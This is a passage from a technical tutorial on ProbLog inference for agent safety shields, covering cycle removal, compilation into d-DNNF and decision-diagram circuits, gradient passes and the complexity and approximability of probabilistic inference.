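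The extra solutions make the computed probabilities wrong. For the earlier program with two smokers, the completion has an additional solution in which b is not stressed and the two smoke because of each other. Its weight is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.072. A system that used the completion would compute 0.06 + 0.072 = 0.132 for a, more than twice the correct value, and the weights of all solutions would add up to 1.072. The same error would occur in a safety program with the rule that a cell is dangerous if it leads to a dangerous cell. Two harmless cells that lead to each other could each make the other dangerous.

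Fierens and colleagues use two methods to prevent this. The proof-based method collects all proofs of the query and the evidence and cuts out the circular parts. If both people in the smoking program may be stressed, it produces a formula equivalent to this one:

```
smokes(a) ⇔ stress(a) or (smokes(b) and influences(b,a))
smokes(b) ⇔ stress(b) or (stress(a) and influences(a,b))
```

The second line has `stress(a)` where the program has `smokes(a)`. If b smokes because of a, then a must have started for a reason other than b, and stress is the only one available.

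The number of chains to consider grows quickly with the number of people. Among ten people who can all influence one another, 109,601 chains lead from one given person to another without visiting anyone twice. A formula can share parts of these chains, but the proof-based method still became too slow on larger networks in the experiments.

The rule-based method adds helper statements and rules until every remaining circle contains a "not", and then takes the completion. A simple way to break a circle is to number the rounds of forward reasoning. For example, a cell is dangerous after round 5 if it was dangerous after round 4 or leads to a cell that was. Each round depends only on the one before, so the circle is gone. This requires a copy of every statement for every round. For 100 cells, 100 rounds are always enough, which makes 10,000 statements instead of 100, though more refined encodings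 need fewer.

The rule-based conversion took at most half a second on every problem that Fierens and colleagues tried. Its formulas were larger than the proof-based ones on small problems but smaller on large problems. Both methods produce bigger formulas when a program has more cycles, which is why removing a few ground rules can shrink a formula so much. According to *Answer Set Counting and its Applications* (2025), a newer tool called aspmc unfolds the cycles and then writes the completion in a way that takes treewidth into account. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and low values make the later steps easier.

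Many shields can avoid cyclic rules if the program numbers its time steps and computes danger only a fixed number of steps ahead, because the danger at one step then depends only on the danger at the next.

### Adding the weights

A probabilistic fact has weight p when it is true and 1 − p when it is false, as in the definition of a world's probability. A statement derived by rules has weight 1 in both cases, because the facts already determine it. For the three actions, the simplest choice is to weight each action by its probability when it is true and by 1 when it is false. Exactly one action is true in each solution, so the product contains that action's probability once.

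The weight of a solution is the product of the weights of its parts, which equals the probability of the corresponding world. To find P(safe), the system adds the requirement that `safe` is true and sums the weights of the remaining solutions. This task is called weighted model counting and has its own research literature. Fierens and colleagues reduced ProbLog queries to it so that ProbLog2 could use existing software.

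### What makes a circuit easy to evaluate

The ghost formula has as many solutions as the table has rows, so it does not yet reduce the computation. Knowledge compilation reduces it by rewriting the formula as a circuit. The circuit's inputs are variables and negated variables, and its inner nodes are "and" and "or". Multiplying at every "and" and adding at every "or" gives the correct probability only if the circuit has two properties.

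A circuit is decomposable if the inputs of each "and" share no variables. Suppose there is fog with probability 0.1 and each of two cameras has a dirty lens with probability 0.1. Both cameras fail if (fog or dirt on lens 1) and (fog or dirt on lens 2). Each bracket has probability 0.19, and multiplying them gives about 0.036. The correct answer is 0.109, about three times as much, because fog appears in both brackets and makes both true at once.

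A circuit is deterministic if no two inputs of the same "or" can be true together. In the burglar alarm program, adding the probabilities of a burglary and an earthquake gives 0.3 instead of the correct 0.28, because the two can happen together.

An equivalent formula can have both properties even when the original has neither. Both cameras fail if there is fog, or if there is no fog and both lenses are dirty. The two cases exclude each other, and no variable occurs twice within a case, so multiplying the probabilities within each case and adding the results gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.109.

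Masina, Civini and colleagues (2026), in *d-DNNF Modulo Theories*, describe a simplified version of the procedure that compilers use to find such a formula. It works on a list of clauses:

1. If a clause leaves only one possibility for a variable, fix that variable and simplify the rest.
2. If the remaining clauses fall into groups that share no variables, compile each group separately and join the results with "and".
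3. Otherwise choose a variable, compile the formula once with the variable true and once with it false, and join the two results with "or".

Step 2 produces only decomposable "and" nodes, and step 3 only deterministic "or" nodes. In the camera example, the compiler branches on fog in step 3. With fog set to false, the formulas for the two lenses share no variables, so step 2 separates them. Step 3 can make the circuit very large, because each branching can double the remaining work. Real compilers therefore store the circuit for each remaining formula and reuse it when the same formula appears in another branch. This often helps a great deal, but for some formulas the circuit still grows exponentially.

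### The ghost program as a circuit

Applied to the ghost program, the procedure runs as follows. The query requires `safe` to be true, so `crash` must be false. This leaves two conditions besides the one about the actions: the agent does not move left if there is a ghost on the left, and likewise for the right. The compiler now branches on `act(dn)`. If it is true, the other actions are false and both conditions hold, whatever the ghosts do. If it is false, the compiler branches on `act(left)`. When that is true, there must be no ghost on the left. When it is false, the agent must be moving right, and there must be no ghost on the right. Merging the two choices gives a circuit with three branches:

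```
safe = act(dn)
       or (act(left)  and no ghost(left))
       or (act(right) and no ghost(right))
```

The negated actions have weight 1, so the circuit can omit them. Replacing "and" by multiplication and "or" by addition gives

P(safe) = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5,

the same as the sum over the table.

*A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) measures the size of a circuit by its number of connections, or edges. This circuit has seven. With ten directions and a ghost sensor for each, the table would have 11,264 rows, but a circuit built the same way would have only 31 edges. The circuit is so much smaller than the table because each ghost matters for only one action. The difference can be much smaller when every hazard affects every action.

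Many definitions include a third property, smoothness, which requires all inputs of an "or" to mention the same variables. The ghost circuit is not smooth, because its first branch leaves out both ghosts. This does not affect probabilities, since a missing ghost would contribute a factor of 0.8 + 0.2 or 0.1 + 0.9, which is 1. But it does make the circuit miscount the safe worlds. With every weight set to 1, the circuit gives 3 instead of 8, the number of safe rows in the table. A compiler can fix this by adding "ghost or no ghost" to the branches where a ghost is missing.

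### Types of circuit

A circuit that is both decomposable and deterministic is called a d-DNNF (deterministic decomposable negation normal form). In negation normal form, "not" appears only in front of variables. Three restricted types of d-DNNF are common in practice.

| Type | How it branches | What the compiler fixes in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Binary decision diagram (BDD) | on one variable at a time | one order of variables for the whole diagram |
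| Sentential decision diagram (SDD) | on formulas that exclude one another and cover all cases | a tree that groups the variables |
| Decision-DNNF | on one variable at a time, with splits into independent parts | nothing, so the order can differ between branches |
| General d-DNNF | on any alternatives that exclude one another | nothing |

The ghost program shows how much the order of variables can affect the size of a BDD. Suppose there are again ten directions, each with a ghost sensor, and the program chooses the action in sequence, using the switches from the previous section. A BDD that tests the switches first has to test only one ghost afterwards, and needs only 20 decision nodes in total. A BDD that tests the ghosts first needs a separate branch for every combination of occupied cells, which takes 1,023 nodes before it reaches the first switch. Finding a good order is therefore a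 large part of the work of building a BDD.

An SDD can branch on the whole choice of action in one step. The three-branch circuit above would be an SDD if it had one more branch, always false, for impossible cases such as two actions at once.

The restrictions on BDDs and SDDs also ensure that two equivalent formulas produce identical diagrams, given the same variable order for BDDs or the same tree for SDDs. A designer who has rewritten a safety rule can therefore check that the new version means the same as the old one by comparing the two diagrams. No efficient equivalence test is known for d-DNNF in general.

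For computing a plain probability, d-DNNF circuits usually perform better than BDDs, which are less general. The first ProbLog system used BDDs, and Fierens and colleagues compared the two in 2013. On a task of classifying linked web pages, d-DNNF circuits handled up to 18 pages, while BDDs handled only three or four, mostly because memory ran out.

A second experiment compared the two ProbLog systems on a grid in which each link between neighbouring points exists with probability 0.5. The query asked whether a path connects two points on the diagonal. The old system answered in 1.2 seconds on average when the points were six diagonal steps apart, but at seven steps all ten runs exceeded the 300-second limit. ProbLog2 took 110 seconds on average at ten steps, where the query involves 320 uncertain links and the table of worlds would have 2<sup>320</sup> rows. At 11 steps only half of its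 runs finished in time, and at 12 none did. Hardware and compilers have improved since then, so the absolute times are out of date, but a small extension may still make a fast program unusable.

Current compilers such as c2d, Dsharp, d4 and SharpSAT-TD typically produce decision-DNNF. *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (2026) reports an older finding by Oztok and Darwiche that the compiler miniC2D is often faster than the standard SDD package but typically produces much larger circuits. A shield evaluates the same circuit many thousands of times, so a smaller circuit usually justifies slower compilation.

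### One pass backwards

A shield could find the safety of each action by evaluating the circuit once per action. For example, setting the weights of `act(dn)` and `act(right)` to 0 gives 0.12, the probability that the agent moves left and is safe. A single backward pass through the circuit gives the results for all actions at once.

This pass computes how strongly the result depends on each input. It starts at the top with the value 1. At an addition, each input receives the same value as the node itself. At a multiplication, each input receives the node's value times the values of the other inputs. In the ghost circuit, this gives:

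| Input | Weight | Derivative of P(safe) |
|---|---|---|
| `act(dn)` | 0.2 | 1 |
| `act(left)` | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| `act(right)` | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| no `ghost(left)` | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| no `ghost(right)` | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The derivatives for the three actions, 1, 0.2 and 0.9, equal the safety values that the previous section found by dividing. This is because P(safe) is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability times its safety, so the derivative with respect to an action's probability is that action's safety. This method doesn't divide, so it gives the correct result even for an action that the policy never takes. The pass takes about as long as the forward evaluation, whether there are three actions or thirty.

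Multiplying an input's weight by its derivative gives the probability that the input is true and the agent is safe. For moving left, the product is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Dividing it by P(safe) gives 0.24, the probability that the agent moved left given that it is safe. Fierens and colleagues use two passes of this kind to answer all queries about a program at once.

A learning algorithm needs the same derivatives. If a neural network outputs the probability of a ghost on the left, the derivative of P(safe) with respect to that probability is −0.6. It is negative because a higher probability of a ghost means a lower probability of no ghost. Raising the output from 0.8 to 0.9 would lower P(safe) by 0.06, to 0.44. The derivatives for the actions show how to make the policy safer. Moving 0.1 of probability from `left` to `dn` raises P(safe) by 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08. Standard training software can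 pass these derivatives on to the networks behind the sensors and the policy.

### Compile once, evaluate at every decision

The procedure above used the probabilities 0.8 and 0.1 only at the end. The rules determine the shape of the circuit, and the sensor readings only fill in numbers. *Optimal Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (2026) likewise reports that aspmc's running time does not depend on the probabilities in a program. A shield can therefore compile its rules before training starts and only evaluate the circuit when the agent has to act. Compilation can take exponential time, while evaluation takes time proportional to the size of the circuit.

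This benefit depends on how the program describes the current state. If the program includes `pedestrian(left)` as an ordinary fact only when a pedestrian is there, the ground program changes from step to step, and so does the circuit. It is better to write a probabilistic fact and set its probability to 1 or 0, which keeps the rules the same and the old circuit valid. There is a similar choice for evidence. ProbLog2 can use known evidence to produce a smaller formula, but it then has to repeat the conversion and compilation whenever the evidence changes. A general circuit may be larger, but it can take in new evidence through weights of 0. With these choices, the program has to be recompiled only when there are new rules or new objects for the rules to refer to.

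In *XLOG*, Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov (2026) ran ProbLog2 on five small programs, including several chains of uncertain links, and it took between 8.5 and 18.6 milliseconds per query. At that speed, 500,000 decisions would take between 71 minutes and 2.6 hours if the system started from the program for each one. In a separate test on chains of links, the compilation algorithm D4 took between 1.2 and 11.7 milliseconds.

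Compilation takes an even larger share of the time on larger problems. *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting* reports SDDs of up to 3,888 elements for a collection of probabilistic networks. Compiling a network and computing how uncertain its answer is took up to 10 seconds, of which the computation on the finished circuit took at most 0.025 seconds.

A smaller input also makes compilation faster. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (Habib, Belle and He, 2026) studies questions about what would have happened if something had been different. The usual method puts two copies of the rules into one program, one for what actually happened and one for the imagined alternative. The paper's method rewrites a single copy instead, which cut compilation and inference time by about 35%.

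Common software used to evaluate circuits more slowly than necessary because it visited their nodes one by one. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) groups the nodes into layers and computes each layer in one operation. The table shows how long a forward and a backward pass took on 128 sets of inputs at once.

| Circuit | Nodes | One by one, processor | KLay, processor | KLay, graphics card |
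|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 2,408 | 17.35 ms | 0.45 ms | 0.46 ms |
| Paths on a 12 × 12 game map | 1,110,234 | 11,485 ms | 18.55 ms | 1.59 ms |

The graphics card has no advantage for the small circuit. At 0.45 milliseconds per evaluation, 500,000 decisions would take less than four minutes, even if the agent made them one at a time and never used the other 127 places. The circuit with a million nodes would take about 13 minutes on the graphics card. Obtaining a circuit of manageable size is usually harder than evaluating it.

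The system of Dubrovin and colleagues also checks the compiler's work by proving that exactly the same assignments satisfy the formula and the circuit. This matters for a safety rule because a faulty circuit would give wrong probabilities at every later decision without any warning. They tested the system on a standard task in which a network learns to recognise handwritten digits from the sums of pairs of digits. The first pass through the training data took 71.7 seconds and later passes took 0.25 seconds. Most of the difference is time spent on the proof, which took about 99% of the preparation time in their test on chains. The proof is needed only once per set of rules, so a minute is easy to justify. However, it starts from the finished formula and does not cover the grounding or the translation of the rules, so the check would miss an error in breaking a circle.

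## How hard inference is in theory

Compiling a ProbLog program into a circuit can take exponential time. A better compiler is unlikely to avoid this for all programs, because computing a success probability is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary Boolean formula, and nobody knows a fast general method for that.

### Finding, counting and comparing

Theorists treat a problem as easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, though finding the proof may take much longer. The standard example is deciding whether some assignment of truth values satisfies a Boolean formula, that is, makes it true.

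A program with n facts of probability 0.5 has 2<sup>n</sup> equally likely worlds. Deciding whether any world contains a crash is a problem in NP, because a single such world proves that the answer is yes. Counting the worlds with a crash is a problem in #P (read "sharp P"), the class of problems of counting such proofs. PP, short for probabilistic polynomial time, contains the yes-or-no version of counting, such as deciding whether more than half of the worlds contain a crash. This version is about as hard as counting, because anyone who can compare the number of crash worlds with any threshold can halve the range of possible numbers each time and find the exact number after about n comparisons.

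A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is #P-complete. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that by a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, a fast algorithm for a #P-complete problem would solve the entire polynomial hierarchy, which includes NP and problems with any fixed number of alternations between "for all" and "there is". No one yet knows whether such an algorithm exists.

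### A formula made of coin flips

To show that ProbLog inference is at least as hard as counting, it is enough to write a formula as a program. Take the formula (x1 or x2) and (not x2 or x3). Each variable becomes a fact with probability 0.5, and each clause gets one rule for every way of making it true:

```
0.5::x1.  0.5::x2.  0.5::x3.
c1 :- x1.      c1 :- x2.
c2 :- \+ x2.   c2 :- x3.
sat :- c1, c2.
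```

Each of the eight worlds has probability 1/8, and four of them satisfy the formula, so P(sat) = 4/8 = 0.5. In general, the number of satisfying assignments is 2<sup>n</sup> × P(sat). The program is only slightly longer than the formula and has no recursion, so a fast inference method would also count the satisfying assignments of any formula quickly, even if the method only worked on programs without recursion.

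Inference on ground programs is also no harder than counting. Cozman and Mauá prove this by turning each probability into equally likely branches. A fact with probability 0.8 becomes five branches, and the fact is true in four of them. In the two-ghost program, the policy has five branches (one for doing nothing, three for left and one for right), the left ghost has five and the right ghost has ten, so there are 5 × 5 × 10 = 250 paths. The agent is safe on 125 of them, so P(safe) is 0.5, as before. Solving a problem in PP means deciding whether more than half of the paths qualify, and here the answer is no because exactly half do.

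A designer usually cares about a threshold other than one half, and Cozman and Mauá handle that by adding a probabilistic fact that acts as a coin. To test whether P(safe) exceeds 0.95, the designer can add a coin with probability 1/1.9 and check whether the probability that "safe" and the coin are both true exceeds one half. Evidence needs a second, fair coin, which decides the outcome in the worlds where the evidence is false, so those worlds favour neither side. For ground programs without circular rules, deciding whether a conditional probability exceeds a given number is therefore PP-complete.

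### What is known about the running time

Hardness in this sense does not prove that inference takes exponential time. Until October 2026, many lower bounds rested on the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for satisfiability with three variables per clause needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables in the formula. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that also counts the solutions. For any fixed number of variables per clause, the exponent in its running time grows like n log log n / √(log n), more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm that counts solutions.

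ProbLog users gain nothing from this in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that reaches the stated bound starts to do better than trying every assignment only when there are at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

A second result from 2026 bears directly on compiled circuits. Suppose that each of two robots picks one of two charging stations:

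```
0.6::goes(r1,a); 0.4::goes(r1,b).
0.3::goes(r2,a); 0.7::goes(r2,b).
taken(S) :- goes(R,S).
no_clash :- taken(a), taken(b).
```

With as many robots as stations, every station is taken exactly when no two robots meet. The probability of that is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. For n robots and n stations, the sum has one product for each of the n! ways to pair robots with stations. This sum is the permanent of the table of probabilities.

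In November 2026, Anthropic proved that circuits of additions and multiplications for the permanent must grow faster than any polynomial in n. According to Fortnow's post, their size is at least 2<sup>Ω((log n)^(4/3))</sup>, where Ω stands for an unspecified constant factor. The bound applies to compiled ProbLog circuits because they use only these two operations and must give the right answer for all probabilities. Therefore, no compiler can produce polynomial-size circuits for the robot program.

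OpenAI published a proof with a slightly weaker bound on the same day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) puts the best known upper bound at about 2<sup>n</sup>, which for 20 robots is about a million, compared with 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> pairings. The true value may lie anywhere between the two bounds. The proof also leaves open whether a #P-complete problem has a fast algorithm of some other kind, since ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply.

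### Two rules for a network

The program for a formula grows with the formula, which might suggest that a short program is safe. The following two rules define when a path leads from one point to another:

```
path(From,To) :- link(From,To).
path(From,To) :- link(From,Via), path(Via,To).
```

If a program has a probabilistic fact for each link in a network, the probability of the query `path(s,t)` is the probability that s can still reach t when links fail at random. Engineers call this two-terminal network reliability. For example, if a network has links from s to a and b, from a to b and t, and from b to t, and each link works with probability 0.5, then 15 of the 32 equally likely worlds contain a path from s to t. The reliability is therefore 15/32, or about 0.47.

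The problem is #P-complete for large networks. According to *Approximating two-terminal network reliability* (2026), it is just as hard if every link fails with probability 1/2, if the links never form a cycle, or if the network can be drawn without crossings and no point has more than three links. The probabilities are difficult to combine because many overlapping paths share links. Recursion is not the cause, since the problem is just as hard without cycles.

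A safety rule such as "a cell is dangerous if it leads to a dangerous cell" has the same form. If the map is large and its links are uncertain, two lines of code can make exact inference impractical. But on a map shaped like a tree, only one path connects any two points, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its links.

### What variables and loops add

Cozman and Mauá worked out how the difficulty depends on the type of program. Their results use the arity of a relation, which is its number of arguments, so `link(From,To)` has arity 2. In the table, "acyclic" means that no statement depends on itself, and "stratified" means that rules may be circular as long as no circle contains a "not". Every entry is a completeness result for deciding whether a probability exceeds a threshold.

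| Program | No variables | Variables, bounded arity | Variables, any arity | Fixed program, growing query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclic | PP | PP<sup>NP</sup> | PEXP | PP |
| Stratified | PP | PP<sup>NP</sup> | PEXP | PP |
| Any, well-founded semantics | PP | PP<sup>NP</sup> | PEXP | PP |
| Any, credal semantics | PP<sup>NP</sup> | PP<sup>NP^NP</sup> | open | PP<sup>NP</sup> |

The first three rows are identical because in all of them, once a total choice has fixed the facts, forward reasoning or the well-founded procedure settles every statement in polynomial time if the program has no variables. All the difficulty therefore comes from the number of total choices. Recursion doesn't raise the worst-case complexity, but it can make inference harder in practice because circular rules can make the Boolean formula much larger.

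Variables can make inference harder because a single rule can stand for a huge number of ground rules. Suppose a rule allows ten drones to land if there are ten free pads, no two of them adjacent. Its body has ten variables, so with 20 pads it has about 10<sup>13</sup> ground versions. Finding one that holds is a search problem like those in NP, and the system has to solve it again in every world. The corresponding complexity class is PP<sup>NP</sup>, which is PP with the added ability to solve any NP problem in a single step.

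If relations can have any number of arguments, the problem can move from PP to PEXP, the counterpart of PP for machines that may run for exponential time. Even the facts may become too numerous. With two constants, a fact with 30 variables and probability 0.5 has over a billion ground versions. Safety rules rarely need so many variables. If, for example, each rule has at most three variables and each relation at most three arguments, the ground program has polynomial size and the problem is in PP again.

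Inference under the credal semantics is harder because a total choice may have many stable models. To find the lower probability of a query, the system has to check whether the query is true in all of them, which is an NP-type problem. Inference also requires checking beforehand that every total choice has at least one stable model, a problem that Cozman and Mauá place at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. ProbLog avoids both checks by rejecting programs whose well-founded model leaves any atom undefined.

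In November 2026, *Optimal Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* extended these results to programs that use weak constraints to rank their stable models. A weak constraint attaches a penalty to a condition, and for each total choice only the stable models with the lowest penalty count. This can narrow the interval between the lower and upper probabilities but never widen it. In the earlier narrow-bridge example, where going is safe with a probability between 0.7 and 1, penalising safe models makes the probability exactly 0.7, and penalising crashes makes it exactly 1.

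Ranking the models does not make probabilities harder to compute. For programs without variables, the problem stays at PP<sup>NP</sup>, since a machine with an NP oracle can use it to find the lowest cost. The complexity is higher for a different task, finding the most probable total choice that explains some evidence.

| Most probable explanation | Without weak constraints | With weak constraints |
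|---|---|---|
| Evidence true in some stable model | NP | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> |
| Evidence true in all stable models | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> |

Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> contains problems of the form "is there an x such that for all y ...?". The upper row changes because one must not only find a stable model in which the evidence holds but also rule out every model with a lower penalty. The task in the lower row already involved checking all stable models, so the extra condition adds no level.

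### Fixed rules and growing data

A designer writes the rules once, while the facts may change with every map or sensor reading, so it helps to separate the effect of longer rules from that of more data. Data complexity measures how the computation needed for inference grows when the rules stay the same and only the facts increase. Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin show in *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* that the data complexity of ProbLog inference is #P-hard. The path program illustrates this, since a larger network only adds facts.

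The last column of Cozman and Mauá's table measures something narrower. It keeps both rules and facts the same, so that only the query and the evidence can grow. Cozman and Mauá prove that even this is PP-complete, with a program of the following form:

```
0.5::on(V).  0.5::plain(V,C).  0.5::negated(V,C).
holds(C) :- on(V), plain(V,C).
holds(C) :- \+ on(V), negated(V,C).
```

Here `on(V)` means that variable V of a formula is true, `plain(V,C)` means that V appears in clause C without a "not", and `negated(V,C)` means that V appears in C with a "not". A long query can encode a whole formula by listing which `plain` and `negated` facts are true and which are false, and then require that every clause hold. The query's probability determines how many assignments satisfy the formula.

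A shield's query is usually just `safe`, so this last kind of growth matters little. The effect of more data depends on the rules. A larger map does not affect rules about neighbouring cells, but a rule about which cells are reachable may use every link in the map.

### What makes a program easy

The best-known condition for fast inference is low treewidth. Treewidth is defined on a graph that has a node for every variable in the program's Boolean formula and an edge between any two variables that appear in the same clause. The variables can be arranged in overlapping groups that form a tree. Each pair of variables joined by an edge must share at least one group, and the groups containing any given variable must be connected within the tree. The width of such an arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth w is the smallest width of any such arrangement.

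An algorithm can then work from the leaves of the tree to its root. For each group it keeps a table with one row for every combination of truth values, and it sums out a variable as soon as no remaining group contains it. There are at most n groups for n variables, so the tables have at most

n × 2<sup>w+1</sup>

rows in total. The number of variables enters only as a factor, while the treewidth is in the exponent. A chain of 1,000 variables has treewidth 1 and needs at most 4,000 rows, although it has 2<sup>1000</sup> assignments. With the same number of variables and a treewidth of 20, the bound is about two billion rows.

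A rectangular grid has a treewidth equal to the number of points on its shorter side. Lengthening a narrow corridor therefore adds little computation, while widening it adds a lot. Cozman and Mauá note that inference in acyclic ground programs is tractable if their treewidth stays below a fixed limit. For programs with cyclic rules, the relevant graph is that of the formula after the cycles are removed, and its treewidth may be larger.

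Inference can be fast even when treewidth is high. A rule that requires 30 independent facts to hold puts 31 variables into one clause, for a treewidth of 30, yet the probability that all 30 facts hold is just the product of their probabilities. Rewriting the program often removes such width. Here, the designer or the compiler can split the rule into a chain of rules with two conditions each, which lowers the treewidth to 2.

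Guarnieri and colleagues identified a class of ProbLog programs for which inference has polynomial data complexity. They needed it for a system that protects medical databases from users who could infer a patient's illness by combining permitted answers with background knowledge. The system describes each user's beliefs as a ProbLog program and refuses a query if the answer could raise the probability of a secret above a threshold, so it must run inference for every request.

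Guarnieri and colleagues call these programs "acyclic", but in a stricter sense than Cozman and Mauá. Cozman and Mauá forbid only cycles that follow the direction of the arrows from conditions to conclusions. Guarnieri and colleagues require that the ground program have no cycles even if one ignores the directions, so at most one route connects any two statements. This is why inference can be polynomial for their acyclic programs and PP-complete for Cozman and Mauá's.

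The stricter condition excludes many sensible safety rules. In the earlier camera example, fog can blind camera 1 and camera 2, and the rule for total failure depends on both. Fog can therefore lead to total failure by two routes, which puts the program outside the class even though its treewidth is only 2. Adding a single fact can also take a program out of the class. In an example by Guarnieri and colleagues, one rule derives B(x) from A(x) and D(x), and another derives it from A(x) and E(x). The program is in the class as long as D and E never hold for the same constant. It contains D(1), so adding E(1) creates a second route from A(1) to B(1), and the program loses the guarantee of polynomial time.

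Whether inference is easy can also depend on what one asks. Cozman and Mauá mention medical networks in which independent diseases cause various findings. The same structure fits a robot with independent faults that switch on warning lights. Let fault f be present with probability p<sub>f</sub>, and let it switch on light l with probability q<sub>fl</sub>. The probability that all lights are off is

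∏<sub>f</sub> [1 − p<sub>f</sub> + p<sub>f</sub> ∏<sub>l</sub> (1 − q<sub>fl</sub>)],

because each fault is either absent or fails to trigger any light. This takes one short calculation per fault. But the probability that two particular lights are on is 1 − P(first off) − P(second off) + P(both off), and for k lights the same method needs 2<sup>k</sup> terms. No method can answer all such questions in polynomial time unless every problem in NP also has a polynomial-time algorithm. A robot can thus reason quickly when nothing seems wrong and more slowly when many warnings appear at once.

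### Which approximations are hard

A shield may not need exact probabilities. The simplest way to estimate a probability is to draw random worlds and count how often the query is true. About 18,500 worlds are enough to get within 0.01 of the correct value with 95% confidence, no matter how many facts the program has. Sampling is therefore feasible in theory if the shield only has to distinguish a 2% risk from a 10% risk.

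The difficulty arises with relative error. An estimate that is off by 0.01 is useless for a crash probability of one in a million. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, define an (ε, δ)-approximation as an estimate whose relative error exceeds ε with probability at most δ. Drawing random worlds achieves this with a number of samples of the order of

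log(2/δ) / (ε² P),

where P is the probability in question. For P = 10<sup>−6</sup>, a relative error of 10% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 370 million samples. P can also shrink exponentially as the program grows. A formula with n variables and one solution has P(sat) = 2<sup>−n</sup>.

A cleverer algorithm cannot remove this problem for all programs. P(sat) is 0 exactly when a formula has no solution, and the same must hold for any estimate of it with a bounded relative error. Computing such an estimate is therefore enough to decide whether the formula has a solution, which makes it NP-hard. Approximation still appears easier than exact counting. Maene and colleagues cite a result by Larry Stockmeyer that a polynomial number of calls to a satisfiability solver is enough, and a later one that reduces this to a logarithmic number. Approximate counting programs rely on such solvers,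 which are often fast in practice.

Formulas that are disjunctions of conjunctions are an important exception. A crash often has this form, for example "the agent moves left and there is a ghost on the left, or it moves right and there is a ghost on the right". It is trivial to find a solution of such a formula, since any conjunction without a contradiction supplies one, so the argument from satisfiability does not apply. Exact counting remains #P-hard. In the 1980s Richard Karp and Michael Luby found a fast way to approximate the probability. Their method takes the conjunctions in a fixed order and works as follows:

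1. Compute the probability of each conjunction and add them up. The sum S is too large if several can be true together.
2. Pick a conjunction at random, in proportion to its probability, and draw a random world in which it is true.
3. Count the draw as a success if no earlier conjunction is also true in that world.
4. Multiply S by the share of successes.

The third step ensures that each world counts only once, however many conjunctions are true in it. In the burglar alarm program, a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, so S is 0.3. The expected share of successes is 0.28/0.3, or about 93%, and multiplying it by S gives the correct probability of 0.28. With m conjunctions, the expected share is at least 1/m, even if the event is extremely rare. For a crash with 20 possible causes and a probability of one in a million, the number of samples needed falls from 370 million to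 at most about 7,400.

The exception covers programs without negation, because a query in such a program is true exactly when at least one of its proofs is. But there may be too many proofs to list, as in large networks, which can have exponentially many paths. For a long time, researchers could approximate two-terminal reliability only in special cases such as networks without cycles. *Approximating two-terminal network reliability* settled the general case in August 2026 with an algorithm that achieves any desired relative error ε, for directed and undirected networks, in time polynomial in the size of the network and 1/ε. *An FPRAS for Counting Common Bases of Two Matroids* (2026) reaches the same result with a slower algorithm, but it also approximates the probability that k paths with no points in common connect k starting points to k destinations, as when k robots have to leave a building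 without crossing each other's routes.

The two-rule path program is hard to solve exactly but, in theory, easy to approximate. The guarantee limits the relative error in the probability that a path exists, which is useful if a path means danger, such as a route by which fire can spread. But if the path is an escape route that exists with probability 0.999999, an estimate with a relative error of 1% is too coarse to measure the one-in-a-million chance of being trapped.

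### Estimating gradients

Training a neural network through a ProbLog program requires derivatives of the success probability, and a compiled circuit supplies all of them in one backward pass. When the circuit is too large, one could hope that estimating a direction of improvement is easier than computing the probability itself. Maene and colleagues prove that in general it is not. The derivative with respect to the probability of a fact x is

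P(q | x true) − P(q | x false).

In the two-ghost program, the agent is safe with probability 0.38 if there is a ghost on the left and 0.98 if there is none, so the derivative of the agent's safety with respect to the probability of a ghost on the left is 0.38 − 0.98 = −0.6. A derivative can therefore be computed from two probabilities. Conversely, a probability P(q) can be computed as a derivative, because if a new fact t is added to the program, P(q) is the derivative of P(q and t) with respect to the probability of t. Computing exact derivatives is therefore as hard as computing exact probabilities, and approximating a derivative to within a given relative error is NP-hard.

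Gradients can become easier to approximate by sampling as training proceeds. Maene and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that learns to read handwritten digits from the sums of pairs of four-digit numbers. If an untrained network guesses at random, the sum 3916 has a probability of about 0.00004, so it takes about 25,000 samples on average to find one that fits. Sampled gradients bore little relation to the true ones at first, but after about 700 training steps the network was confident enough for them to be accurate. They prove that this happens when one explanation accounts for nearly all of the probability. In the worst case, however, the network must already classify all but a constant number of the inputs correctly, and on large problems it may never reach that point by sampling alone.

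They also warn against judging an estimator by its variance. If the true gradient is close to zero, an estimator can achieve low variance by always returning zero, but the network then learns nothing. Their own estimator, WeightME, samples only from the worlds in which the query is true. Under mild assumptions, the number of samples it needs does not grow with the size of the formula, but drawing them requires a satisfiability solver.

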